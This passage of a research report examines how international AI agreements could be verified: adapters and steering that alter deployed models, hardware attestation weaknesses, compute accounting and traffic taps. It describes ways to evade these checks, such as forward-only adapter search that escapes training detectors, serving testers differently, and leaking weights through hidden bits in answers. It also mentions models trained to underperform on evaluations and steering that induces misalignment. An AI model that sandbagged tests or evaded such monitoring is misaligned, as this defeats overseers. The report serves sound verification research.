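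The operator doesn't need to train the adapter on the monitored chips. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, each fine-tuning run took about 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or similar chip. A rank-1 adapter for all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million values, or 6 megabytes. Even the 1-megabit-per-second link that Scher and Thiergart suggest could carry it in 48 seconds. If the operator does train on site, they could mix LoRA training with inference, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the hardest disguise to detect.

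### How far small adapters can go

LoRA often works about as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found no difference between the two in supervised training on small and medium datasets, or in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It attributes the reinforcement learning result to the small amount of information in rewards. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit (right or wrong), the adapter has to learn at most 320,000 bits, and it has 3 million values in which to store them.

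LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the adapter. Other comparisons find a small gap more generally. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a controlled comparison in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make models follow human preferences, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a test on LLaMA 7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. That result matters here because reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes what a model refuses to do.

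Much smaller changes can also affect a model's behavior. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to adapters in which a few trained numbers control fixed patterns across the whole model. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics tests.

| Values trained | Size at 2 bytes each | Average score | Share of the full gain |
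|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The best-known result, a rise from 76% to 91% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with 13 values, also depends on which baseline is used. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, which would make the gain less than 4 points. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed larger adapters than Qwen models, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Supervised training with 13 values reached only 83%, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning.

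Adapters this small can be trained without a backward pass. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) loaded one candidate adapter at a time into an ordinary inference engine, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model to choose the next candidate. With up to four trained values, this method matched or beat GRPO while using about 30% of the computation and no more memory than inference. The clearest gains over GRPO were on Qwen models. The base weights stay fixed and the chip runs only forward passes throughout the search, so neither a weight hash nor a detector that looks for backward passes would reveal it.

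Such tiny adapters can hardly store new knowledge, so the base weights may still limit what a model can do with them. Morris and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies abilities that the base model already has. If so, evaluators could discover many of these abilities by fine-tuning the model themselves before approving it. This is a good reason to evaluate models that way, but step 2 still fails. Adapters can also be large. At rank 256, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million values, almost a tenth as many as the model, which leaves plenty of room for new knowledge.

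An evaluation of a fully fine-tuned copy also cannot substitute for an evaluation of the same model with an adapter. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave very different structures in the weight matrices. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does.

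### Learned prompts, system prompts and long contexts

A learned prompt is a set of vectors that training has adjusted to produce a desired behavior. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator adds these vectors to the model's input or intermediate layers without changing the weights. The vectors needn't correspond to any words, so a log of the text that users and operators typed wouldn't contain them. Training them normally requires computing gradients, which an inference-only rule would forbid, but a facility could load vectors trained elsewhere.

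Ordinary text can also have large effects. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method in which a language model reads records of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt to prevent similar failures. Across six tasks, the rewritten prompts beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The GRPO runs stopped at 24,000 attempts, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. An operator who is not allowed to train a model can evidently still gain a lot by improving its prompt.

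Context can affect a model's safety as well as its ability. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which examples from one narrow subject, placed in the context, led models to give misaligned answers on many other subjects without any change to their weights.

Some systems keep revising their context. The system in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) updates a stored set of instructions after each example it works on. This closely resembles learning, and the updates persist from one task to the next, but they change only text outside the weights.

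### Steering the activations

Activation steering adds a vector v to the activations h of selected layers while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Ostermann and colleagues stress that steering is easy to reverse, since the operator only has to stop adding the vector. This is convenient, but a dishonest operator could also remove the vector before an inspection.

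Cao and colleagues compared steering with LoRA fine-tuning on six models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to write insecure code, a narrow task that can make a model misbehave more broadly. They then derived steering vectors from the copy and applied them to the original. For four of the models, the table shows what share of the answers to a set of harmful requests were both harmful and coherent.

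| Model | Original | LoRA fine-tuned | Original weights, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

On every model tested, steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning the vectors came from. Vectors from a copy trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on the vector. In a separate series on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at steering strength 1 to 37% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Another language model graded all the answers, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Cao and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover any steering in the deployed system as well as the weights.

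Steering is a less precise way to control a model's behavior than prompting. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviors, with scores out of 100. For misaligned behaviors such as deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. For imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Across all behaviors, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found prompting more effective overall, and its advantage grew as the target behavior became more specific.

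A blanket ban on steering would also remove a safety tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model toward honesty then lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

### Decoding, retrieval and tools

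At temperature T, the serving program picks token i with a probability proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/T), where ℓᵢ is the model's score for that token. Suppose a model has only two ways to begin its answer to a harmful request, and at temperature 1 it refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds of refusal fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, and it complies about 9% of the time. Evaluators who always took the most probable token would never see it comply. The temperature is a single number in the serving program. Because that program may run on the host, the temperature may never be stored in the chip's memory as a parameter.

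Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Memory systems do the same with notes from earlier conversations. The collection is usually stored on ordinary servers, and only the selected text reaches the chip, where it temporarily occupies the key-value cache. Retrieval can give a model facts that its weights never contained. Bas and Novak's results suggest that steering does this poorly. A model that can't answer a dangerous technical question in an evaluation might be able to answer it when given the right documents.

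Surrounding software can raise a model's abilities just by using it more often. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer, 20 independent attempts succeed with probability:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Other programs let the model search the web, run code or operate equipment. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a second model that reviews tool calls and gives feedback. Rewriting only the reviewer's prompt raised scores on two parts of a tool-use benchmark from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%. These gains are small, but access to a tool can matter more, because a model without network access can't send an email however capable it is. The tools often run on the customer's computers, where a chip in the operator's data center can't check them.

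### Attesting the whole computation

The most direct response is to extend attestation from the base weights to everything else that affects the output. Li and colleagues built a service that illustrates this for one adapter. The machine starts from a fixed, read-only software image whose hash the parties have approved. The program hashes the model files and passes the same bytes in memory to the inference library. If the library reopened the files instead, it could load files that someone had replaced after the check.

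A correct hash doesn't prove that the adapter has any effect, because the program might never load it or might set its scale γ to zero. This matters if the approved adapter is meant to make the model safer. Li and colleagues therefore check the number and shape of the adapter's matrices and fix its scale. They also run the model with the adapter on, off and set to zero. The outputs with the adapter off and set to zero should match each other and differ from the output with it on.

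Inside the protected environment, inference took about 0.9% longer with the protected service than without it, and produced identical tokens in all 400 test dialogues. These results are encouraging, but the model had only 0.6 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary processor with a single adapter.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which one signed statement covers the base model and its adapter, and another ties each output to the system prompt and the inputs. The system hashes the weights only once, at startup, so it relies on other protections against later changes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts for inference could also show that certain safeguards were in place, such as an automated system that oversees the deployed model.

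Ordinary customization makes it difficult to attest every part of a model's configuration. If 1,000 customers each revise their system prompt once a week, that makes 52,000 new configurations a year, before counting retrieved documents and memory. No regulator could evaluate them all. A workable scheme would probably require the operator to get approval for the parts that change fairly rarely, which are the base weights, adapters, learned prompts, steering vectors, range of decoding settings and inference program. The operator would only have to log hashes of prompts, retrieved text and memory. Re-running a random sample of the full records could then expose an undeclared adapter or instruction, unless its effect was very small.

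### Approving adapters and limiting what a server loads

A regulator could approve adapters one at a time and have servers reject any without the regulator's signature. This would work better for a hospital that updates its adapter twice a year than for a company that trains a new one for every customer. The regulator would also have to approve each adapter's scaling factor and the base model it belongs to.

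Such a scheme needs a list of permitted adapters, because a list of forbidden ones would be easy to get around. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that for any invertible matrix V, the adapters (B, A) and (BV⁻¹, VA) make the same change to the weights. Their files have different hashes, so banning one hash would leave countless equivalent adapters available.

Combinations of adapters are harder to approve than single adapters, partly because 1,000 approved adapters can form 499,500 pairs. Ostermann and colleagues note that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains difficult, so two adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together. Allowing only one adapter per request would avoid most of this problem and probably inconvenience few customers.

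A size limit would be simpler to enforce than individual approval, but the results with 13 values suggest that the limit would have to be close to zero. Cao and colleagues also cite research in which a single rank-1 adapter made a model broadly misaligned. A server could instead reject all adapters, learned prompts and steering vectors. That would be reasonable for a few especially dangerous models, but it would remove much of what business customers pay for.

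If steering vectors were banned, the operator could still change the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a form of activation steering, because a prompt also changes the activations for the tokens that follow. They trained small models to reproduce those changes directly, and these models worked better than earlier steering methods. An operator may therefore be able to use a prompt to get the same behavior as a banned steering vector. A ban on steering vectors is still worth having where nobody needs steering, since text is much easier to log and read than a vector.

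### Testing behavior

Tests of the deployed service can detect a change in behavior regardless of its cause. A regulator could repeat the safety evaluation at random times through the interface customers use, without needing to know about every adapter, document and setting. Customers could revise their prompts freely as long as the service kept passing.

Tests of a service's behavior would have to allow for legitimate differences from the approved model. A company may want its assistant to discuss only the company's products, and a detector that compares outputs with the approved model's would register this as a large change. A better test would check specific limits, such as whether the service helps with a prohibited task, and ignore changes in tone or subject.

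As with a substituted model, the operator can treat the tester differently from other users. This is especially easy with adapters, because the server only has to choose which one to use for each request. Petrie and colleagues write that developers can also train models to underperform on evaluations, and that making tests robust to this is a very hard open problem. Random checks on a complete record of traffic would help with an operator who treats testers differently, but they wouldn't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody had used yet.

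## Whether the chip's report can be trusted

Weight snapshots, telemetry readings and attested hashes all come from a chip that the operator may own. The operator may also control the software around the chip, and can open the server at any time. The verifier therefore has to consider what could go wrong between the chip's sensor or memory and the report the verifier receives.

### From the sensor to the verifier

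| Step | What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chip takes a reading | The sensor is accurate and nobody alters the value | Software returns an invented number |
| Firmware processes the reading | The firmware is the approved version | Modified firmware leaves things out |
| The chip signs the report | The signing key has never left the chip | Someone with a copy of the key signs false reports |
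| The report travels to the verifier | The report is new and comes from the right chip | The operator sends an old report |
| The verifier checks the signature | The manufacturer made and certified the chip honestly | A hidden flaw affects every chip of that model |

Even an unaltered reading may be inaccurate. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's documentation specifies an accuracy of 5% for power readings on two old generations of chips, but no figure for the A100's total-energy counter. If every counter in a facility with 10,000 chips read 5% too low, the unreported energy would equal the consumption of 500 chips.

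A random challenge stops the operator from replaying an old report of a weight hash. Telemetry is a continuous stream, so every batch of readings needs a fresh challenge to stop the operator from presenting yesterday's inference readings as today's.

Rollback means reinstalling old firmware that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. A chip with rollback protection stores a minimum version number in secure memory and does not run older firmware. After fixing a flaw, the manufacturer raises the minimum.

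### What current GPUs provide

Rahman and Tajdari say their training detector needs three guarantees from the hardware. The monitor must read the counters through a path the operator can't tamper with. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, in a way that prevents replay. Secure boot must also protect the monitoring software, including the classifier, because an operator could otherwise install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

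Current data-center GPUs have parts of all three:

| Guarantee | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Counters on the chip, and small built-in processors that could read them | Software under the operator's control normally collects the readings |
| Signed channel | A key fused into the chip at manufacture, which signs reports about firmware | Signed telemetry with a fresh challenge for each batch |
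| Secure boot of the monitor | Secure boot for the GPU's own firmware, and protected environments on the host processor | A standard monitor that runs inside this protection |

Most of what is missing looks like firmware work that NVIDIA could do. Physical protection is harder. According to a RAND report cited by Ansari, the H100's security features were designed for clouds shared by many customers and don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

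Researchers have also repeatedly broken commercial trusted hardware. Ansari lists attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe on Intel's SGX, an older protected environment. Intel issued updates in response to many such flaws, but these help a verifier only if it can confirm that the chip has installed them.

Updates are less useful against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That position is reasonable when the cloud provider guards the machines and the customer is the suspect, but under an agreement between states, the suspect has the machines. TEE.fail also affects the H100 indirectly, because a protected environment on the host processor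 checks the chip's attestation reports.

### Why physical possession helps the operator

The manufacturer has to finalize a chip's defenses before selling it. The operator can then study them for years, ruin some chips for practice, and try again. Types of attack include disturbing the power supply so that a security check gives the wrong result, measuring physical traces of a secret key, and altering the circuits themselves.

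Ansari groups the likely attackers by their resources. Companies would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which good secure boot can address. Well-funded groups could buy equipment to measure or disturb a chip. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits and read its internal signals, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible.

This argument holds only if every chip has its own key and the laboratory finds no flaw that works on all of them. A state might need to take apart only a few chips to find a flaw it could then exploit through software.

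Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation and its firmware checks. He relies on later inspection because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if its packaging shows signs of being opened. The inspector also needs to find only one damaged chip from each forbidden run.

In the earlier example, a year-long run occupied at least 314 of a prover's 100,000 H100s. If the prover tampered with all 314, then 771 random inspections would have a 91% chance of reaching at least one of them. That assumes inspectors always recognize tampering. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance of catching the prover falls to 70%, and the verifier needs about 1,470 inspections to raise it to 90%. The prover might also claim that the chips it tampered with had failed and been scrapped, so the rules should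 require it to keep failed chips for inspection.

### Tamper-proof, tamper-evident and tamper-responding hardware

Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every attack. Nobody can show that hardware meets this standard, because that would mean ruling out methods that attackers haven't invented yet. An attack on tamper-evident hardware may succeed, but it leaves a mark that an inspector can find. Tamper-responding hardware detects an attack as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip.

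A tamper-responding enclosure typically has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the main power is off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The paper still judged that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

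AI chips are harder to enclose than these small security devices because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. Either the heat has to pass through the enclosure's wall, or air or liquid has to carry it out through openings that an attacker could exploit.

Repairs are another problem. A larger enclosure is easier to add to existing equipment, but someone will need to open it more often. If 5% of chips need a repair each year, an enclosure around one chip has a 95% chance of staying closed for the year. With eight chips the chance is 66%, and with 72, the number in one of NVIDIA's large racks, it is about 2%. The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside, or inspectors could supervise each repair.

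Ansari argues that tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, is the right standard between states. On this view, the hardware must make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other groups, and detectable when a state does it. This fits Shavit's assumption that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Tamper evidence is also easier to build, since seals and cameras need no self-destruct mechanism. Some Cold War seals were reportedly defeated, but an operator would struggle to defeat the seals and cameras on a large share of its chips unnoticed.

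Tamper evidence doesn't stop a state that openly abandons an agreement from removing the chip's restrictions. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove them. Few states would welcome hardware in their data centers that can destroy itself, particularly if a rival helped design it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. For verification alone, tamper evidence seems the better choice.

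### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The most ambitious design for a trustworthy report is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In this design, the guarantee processor that could hash weights as they enter the accelerator's enclosure has a much wider role:

1. The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator. It may also read the accelerator's memory.
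2. It checks a sample of the accelerator's work by repeating it. The designers would like it to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total.
3. It encrypts outgoing data so that only named chips can read it. The guarantee processors therefore know which accelerators are working together.
4. They combine their records and sign a general claim, such as that a training run used fewer than a stated number of operations. The claim need not reveal the exact number or any details of the model.
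5. If the parties have agreed on rules for the chip, the guarantee processor can refuse work that breaks them. It can also stop the accelerator if the operator hasn't installed a required update, perhaps every three months.

Where the guarantee processor sits affects how much computation encryption takes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to its high-bandwidth memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do this work, but the difference is a reason to place the boundary around the chip and its memory rather than between them.

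The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or every change could require approval from a group of states. Ansari points out that the enclosure is easier to harden than security circuits scattered across a chip, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through another processor.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested that the design's on-chip verification would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues included chip registration, factory monitoring and physical inspections in their account of how the design could support international agreements. The later account is more convincing, because a guarantee processor can't report on chips that don't have one. It also can't detect how people will use a result. For example,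 a search for software flaws looks the same whether the operator plans to repair them or exploit them.

Little of this exists yet. One flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use at high resolution. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers, and EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on signed training records that rely on commercial trusted hardware. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attack. Its designers had hoped to have it ready for large-scale use by 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

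### Back doors and open designs

A valid signature provides little assurance if the manufacturer helps the operator cheat. Shavit notes that the two could agree on firmware with a hidden way to switch off logging. The chip would then correctly attest that it was running the manufacturer's signed firmware. This is an obvious worry for China if it has to verify American data centers that use American chips. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering by states a more serious threat than state attacks on individual chips, because one change during design or manufacturing can affect an entire production run.

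Publishing the design of the guarantee processor would address some of this suspicion. The design of a small security processor reveals fewer trade secrets than that of an accelerator, and designers could start from open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Each side's experts could study the design, then pick finished chips at random and take them apart to check that they match. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the experts would still have to recognize the alteration.

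Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the answer that at least two give. A single dishonest supplier then couldn't falsify the answer, although its processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator. Designers could also use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. Someone planting a back door at the factory wouldn't know which arrangement the verifier would later choose.

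The accelerator's design would probably remain secret. The guarantee processor can monitor traffic to and from the accelerator without relying on what happens inside it, but may still depend on it to provide an accurate copy of the accelerator's memory. Open designs therefore reduce, but do not eliminate, the hardware that a rival has to take on trust.

### Chips already sold

Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade or even locate these chips. They limit how small a run the verifier can reliably detect. At 40% of nominal speed, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could reach the 10²⁴-operation cap in MIRI's draft agreement in about three days.

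For chips that the verifier can find, there are several ways to add protection:

| Addition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware | Fastest to distribute | The manufacturer has to sign it, and it relies on the chip's existing security |
| A replacement network card | Sees traffic between servers and can come from another manufacturer | Can't directly see traffic that stays inside a server |
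| A plug-in card that reads the chip's memory | Can use an existing slot | The operator may be able to falsify the data on its way to the card |
| Seals, cameras and enclosures | Work with many types of chip | Show tampering, but not what the chip computed |

An added part is easier to disconnect than one built into the chip, so the first three options and a meter that the verifier owns would also benefit from the fourth option.

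### How long it would take

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a usable tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years. A fuller system could be in use within two to four years if it relied on firmware or added parts that fit existing equipment easily. Getting accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor into wide use in frontier development would take longer, an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. That includes one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. The research projects would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, which is small for the chip industry.

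Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms by their readiness. These are the ratings most relevant to a trustworthy report:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation based on commercial features | Near-term, needing engineering but no fundamental research |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a state | Needs research and development |
| Claims verified by a flexHEG | Needs research and development |
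| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several states' cryptographic keys | Speculative |

The ratings are Ansari's judgments from a review of published work. He did not survey experts or test any hardware, and he chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress they haven't published.

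Ansari takes development times from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The similar total in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is weak confirmation, because Onni Aarne was an author of both estimates.

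If work had started when Ansari published his taxonomy, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari thinks governments could lose much of their leverage over chip design by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train across scattered sites. In the pessimistic case, even chips that were widespread by late 2031 would arrive with almost no time to spare.

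## Proving that no forbidden training took place

Even a report that nobody could have falsified covers only one chip. If the chip's log shows that it ran an approved model all year, the operator could still have trained a forbidden model on other chips in the next rack or at another site, including chips the verifier doesn't know about. To conclude that an operator did no forbidden training, the verifier needs evidence about all the operator's chips for the whole period.

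*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the conclusion that no forbidden training took place into four claims: the operator's declarations of what it ran are true, the declared work follows the rules, the known chips did nothing else on a large scale, and there is no large collection of unknown chips. An evader needs to make only one claim false and will choose the one that the verifier checks least well. If the verifier would catch hidden work on known chips 95% of the time but find a secret site only 30% of the time, the evader will use a secret site and be caught about 30% of the time.

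### Compute accounting

Compute accounting deals with the known chips. The verifier doesn't have to recognize forbidden training. It tries to show that permitted work used so much of the chips' capacity that too little was left for a forbidden run:

1. The operator lists its chips, and inspectors confirm the list.
2. The operator declares every job the chips ran, including the models, data and code. It does this confidentially, through a trusted cluster or similar technology.
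3. The verifier re-runs random parts of the declared jobs, as it would with segments of a training record. This includes scientific simulations, which it can restart from a saved state.
4. The verifier adds up the operations that the confirmed jobs needed and converts them into chip-hours.
5. It subtracts these from the chip-hours available. The remainder limits how much hidden work the chips could have done.

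Harack and colleagues propose a similar division of labor, with purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers and a separate, mutually verified data center for the private computations.

The conversion in step 4 is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (nominal operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's nominal speed that goes into useful work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Even a small error in the verifier's estimate can leave significant time for hidden work. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% utilization and the declared jobs seem to fill the whole year. If the operator actually reached 42%, the jobs took only 95.2% of the year, and the other 4.8% is unaccounted for.

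Assuming a higher utilization closes this gap but makes honest operators look guilty. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator reaches 40%, the declared jobs appear to account for only 80% of its chip-hours. The verifier could help the operator become more efficient, but rival states may not want to share that knowledge.

The verifier could also estimate the number of operations the chips perform from external sensors, but would have to allow for repeated work, because training programs often discard activations to save memory and recompute them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises training from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, so an operator that falsely claimed to do this could use a quarter of its operations for something else. The tests on A100 chips also showed that energy readings are a weak guide to the number of operations.

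The operator could also inflate the account, for example by declaring the same job twice or including operations that don't affect the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checks for both, and describes the useless operations as harder to deal with.

### What fits in the remainder

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the verifier accounts for 95% of a year's capacity. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips:

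5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The remainder is less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but six times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and 63 times the cap in MIRI's draft agreement. It also grows with time, so after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would fit within it.

| Largest run that must not fit | Capacity that may remain unexplained over a year | Equivalent number of chips |
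|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 7.9% | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.79% | 790 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.079% | 79 |
| 10²³ operations | 0.0079% | 8 |

Utilization is hard to estimate, so a gap of 5% would be a good result. Reducing the gap to 0.079% looks infeasible, because ordinary breakdowns alone take up more time than that. Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Even if each restart took only five minutes, the cluster was idle for about 2.7% of the time. A power meter could confirm much of this idle time, but probably not precisely enough to reach 0.079%.

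Fine-tuning takes so little compute that it would fit in any realistic gap in the compute accounts. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 29 chip-hours. The operator in the example has 877 million chip-hours a year, so to rule out such a run the verifier would have to account for all but one part in 30 million of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its goal to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Compute accounting is therefore useful for verifying a high compute cap, but an inference-only rule or a model freeze needs other evidence.

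### Fingerprinting a facility's traffic

Hidden work is less useful if its results can't leave the data center. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for traffic taps meant mainly to stop such results from getting out unnoticed. The taps are part of a gateway between the data center and the outside world. The gateway computes one hash for each group of data packets, and both sides record when each hash arrives.

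Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, a secure facility re-runs both prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match shows that the declared work accounts for that traffic.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which have no electronics and divert some of the light into a second fiber, let each side observe the other's equipment. The operator can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else reaches the verifier.

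The gateway also removes messages hidden outside the packets' contents. It releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces freely chosen values, such as some connection numbers, with random ones. Whoever chose the random values could use them to send a message, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two.

Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year, stored on disks that cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The verifier could guess the contents of very short messages by hashing every likely possibility, so each hash should cover at least about ten tokens.

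So far the device exists only as a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. The facility in the storage example would send out 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built traffic scrubbers that handle 100 gigabits per second, so the speed problem is probably solvable. But nobody has tested the complete design against an operator trying to get data past it.

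The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Re-running has to tolerate small numerical differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model could leak in under three days and a 6-megabyte adapter in about a second. Exactly reproducible inference could nearly eliminate this leak. DeepSeek has released software for this, which Cankaya and colleagues say is efficient enough for commercial use.

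The hashes also can't show what happened inside the facility. An operator could train a forbidden model there, use it on the same chips and send out only a few conclusions. The design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming data, and it relies on inspectors to rule out every other connection, such as a concealed radio. Cankaya and colleagues say the verifier also needs checks on how much work the chips are doing, and they are developing taps for the cables inside the data center.

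### Combining chips, taps, sensors and people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and external sensors combined with re-running. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer could support the whole conclusion by itself. The table shows how the layers would answer three of the questions.

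| Question | Chip records | Network taps | External sensors and re-running | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declarations true? | Signed certificates naming the code and data behind each result | Traffic between chips fits the declared job | Re-run samples give the declared results | Engineers who worked on the job |
| Did known chips do other large jobs? | A protected count of certificates exposes missing ones | Some traffic fits no declared job | Compute accounting | Engineers and data center staff |
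| Are there unknown chips? | Chips refuse work that breaks the rules | Sealed servers refuse such work | Inspectors track chips from the factory | Builders, suppliers and finance staff |

For the remaining question, whether the declared work is permitted, the verifier would test the declared models, data and code in a protected environment.

Of the ways to check for forbidden training, reports from employees could be available soonest. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, any of whom might report a violation. To protect those who do, the operator would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the operator couldn't tell who had reported something. A small, carefully chosen team might still keep a violation secret, and such a team can do more as AI takes over engineering work.

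### Do layers multiply the difficulty?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the six layers "largely independent". Independence makes extra layers more valuable. If two checks each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations escape both.

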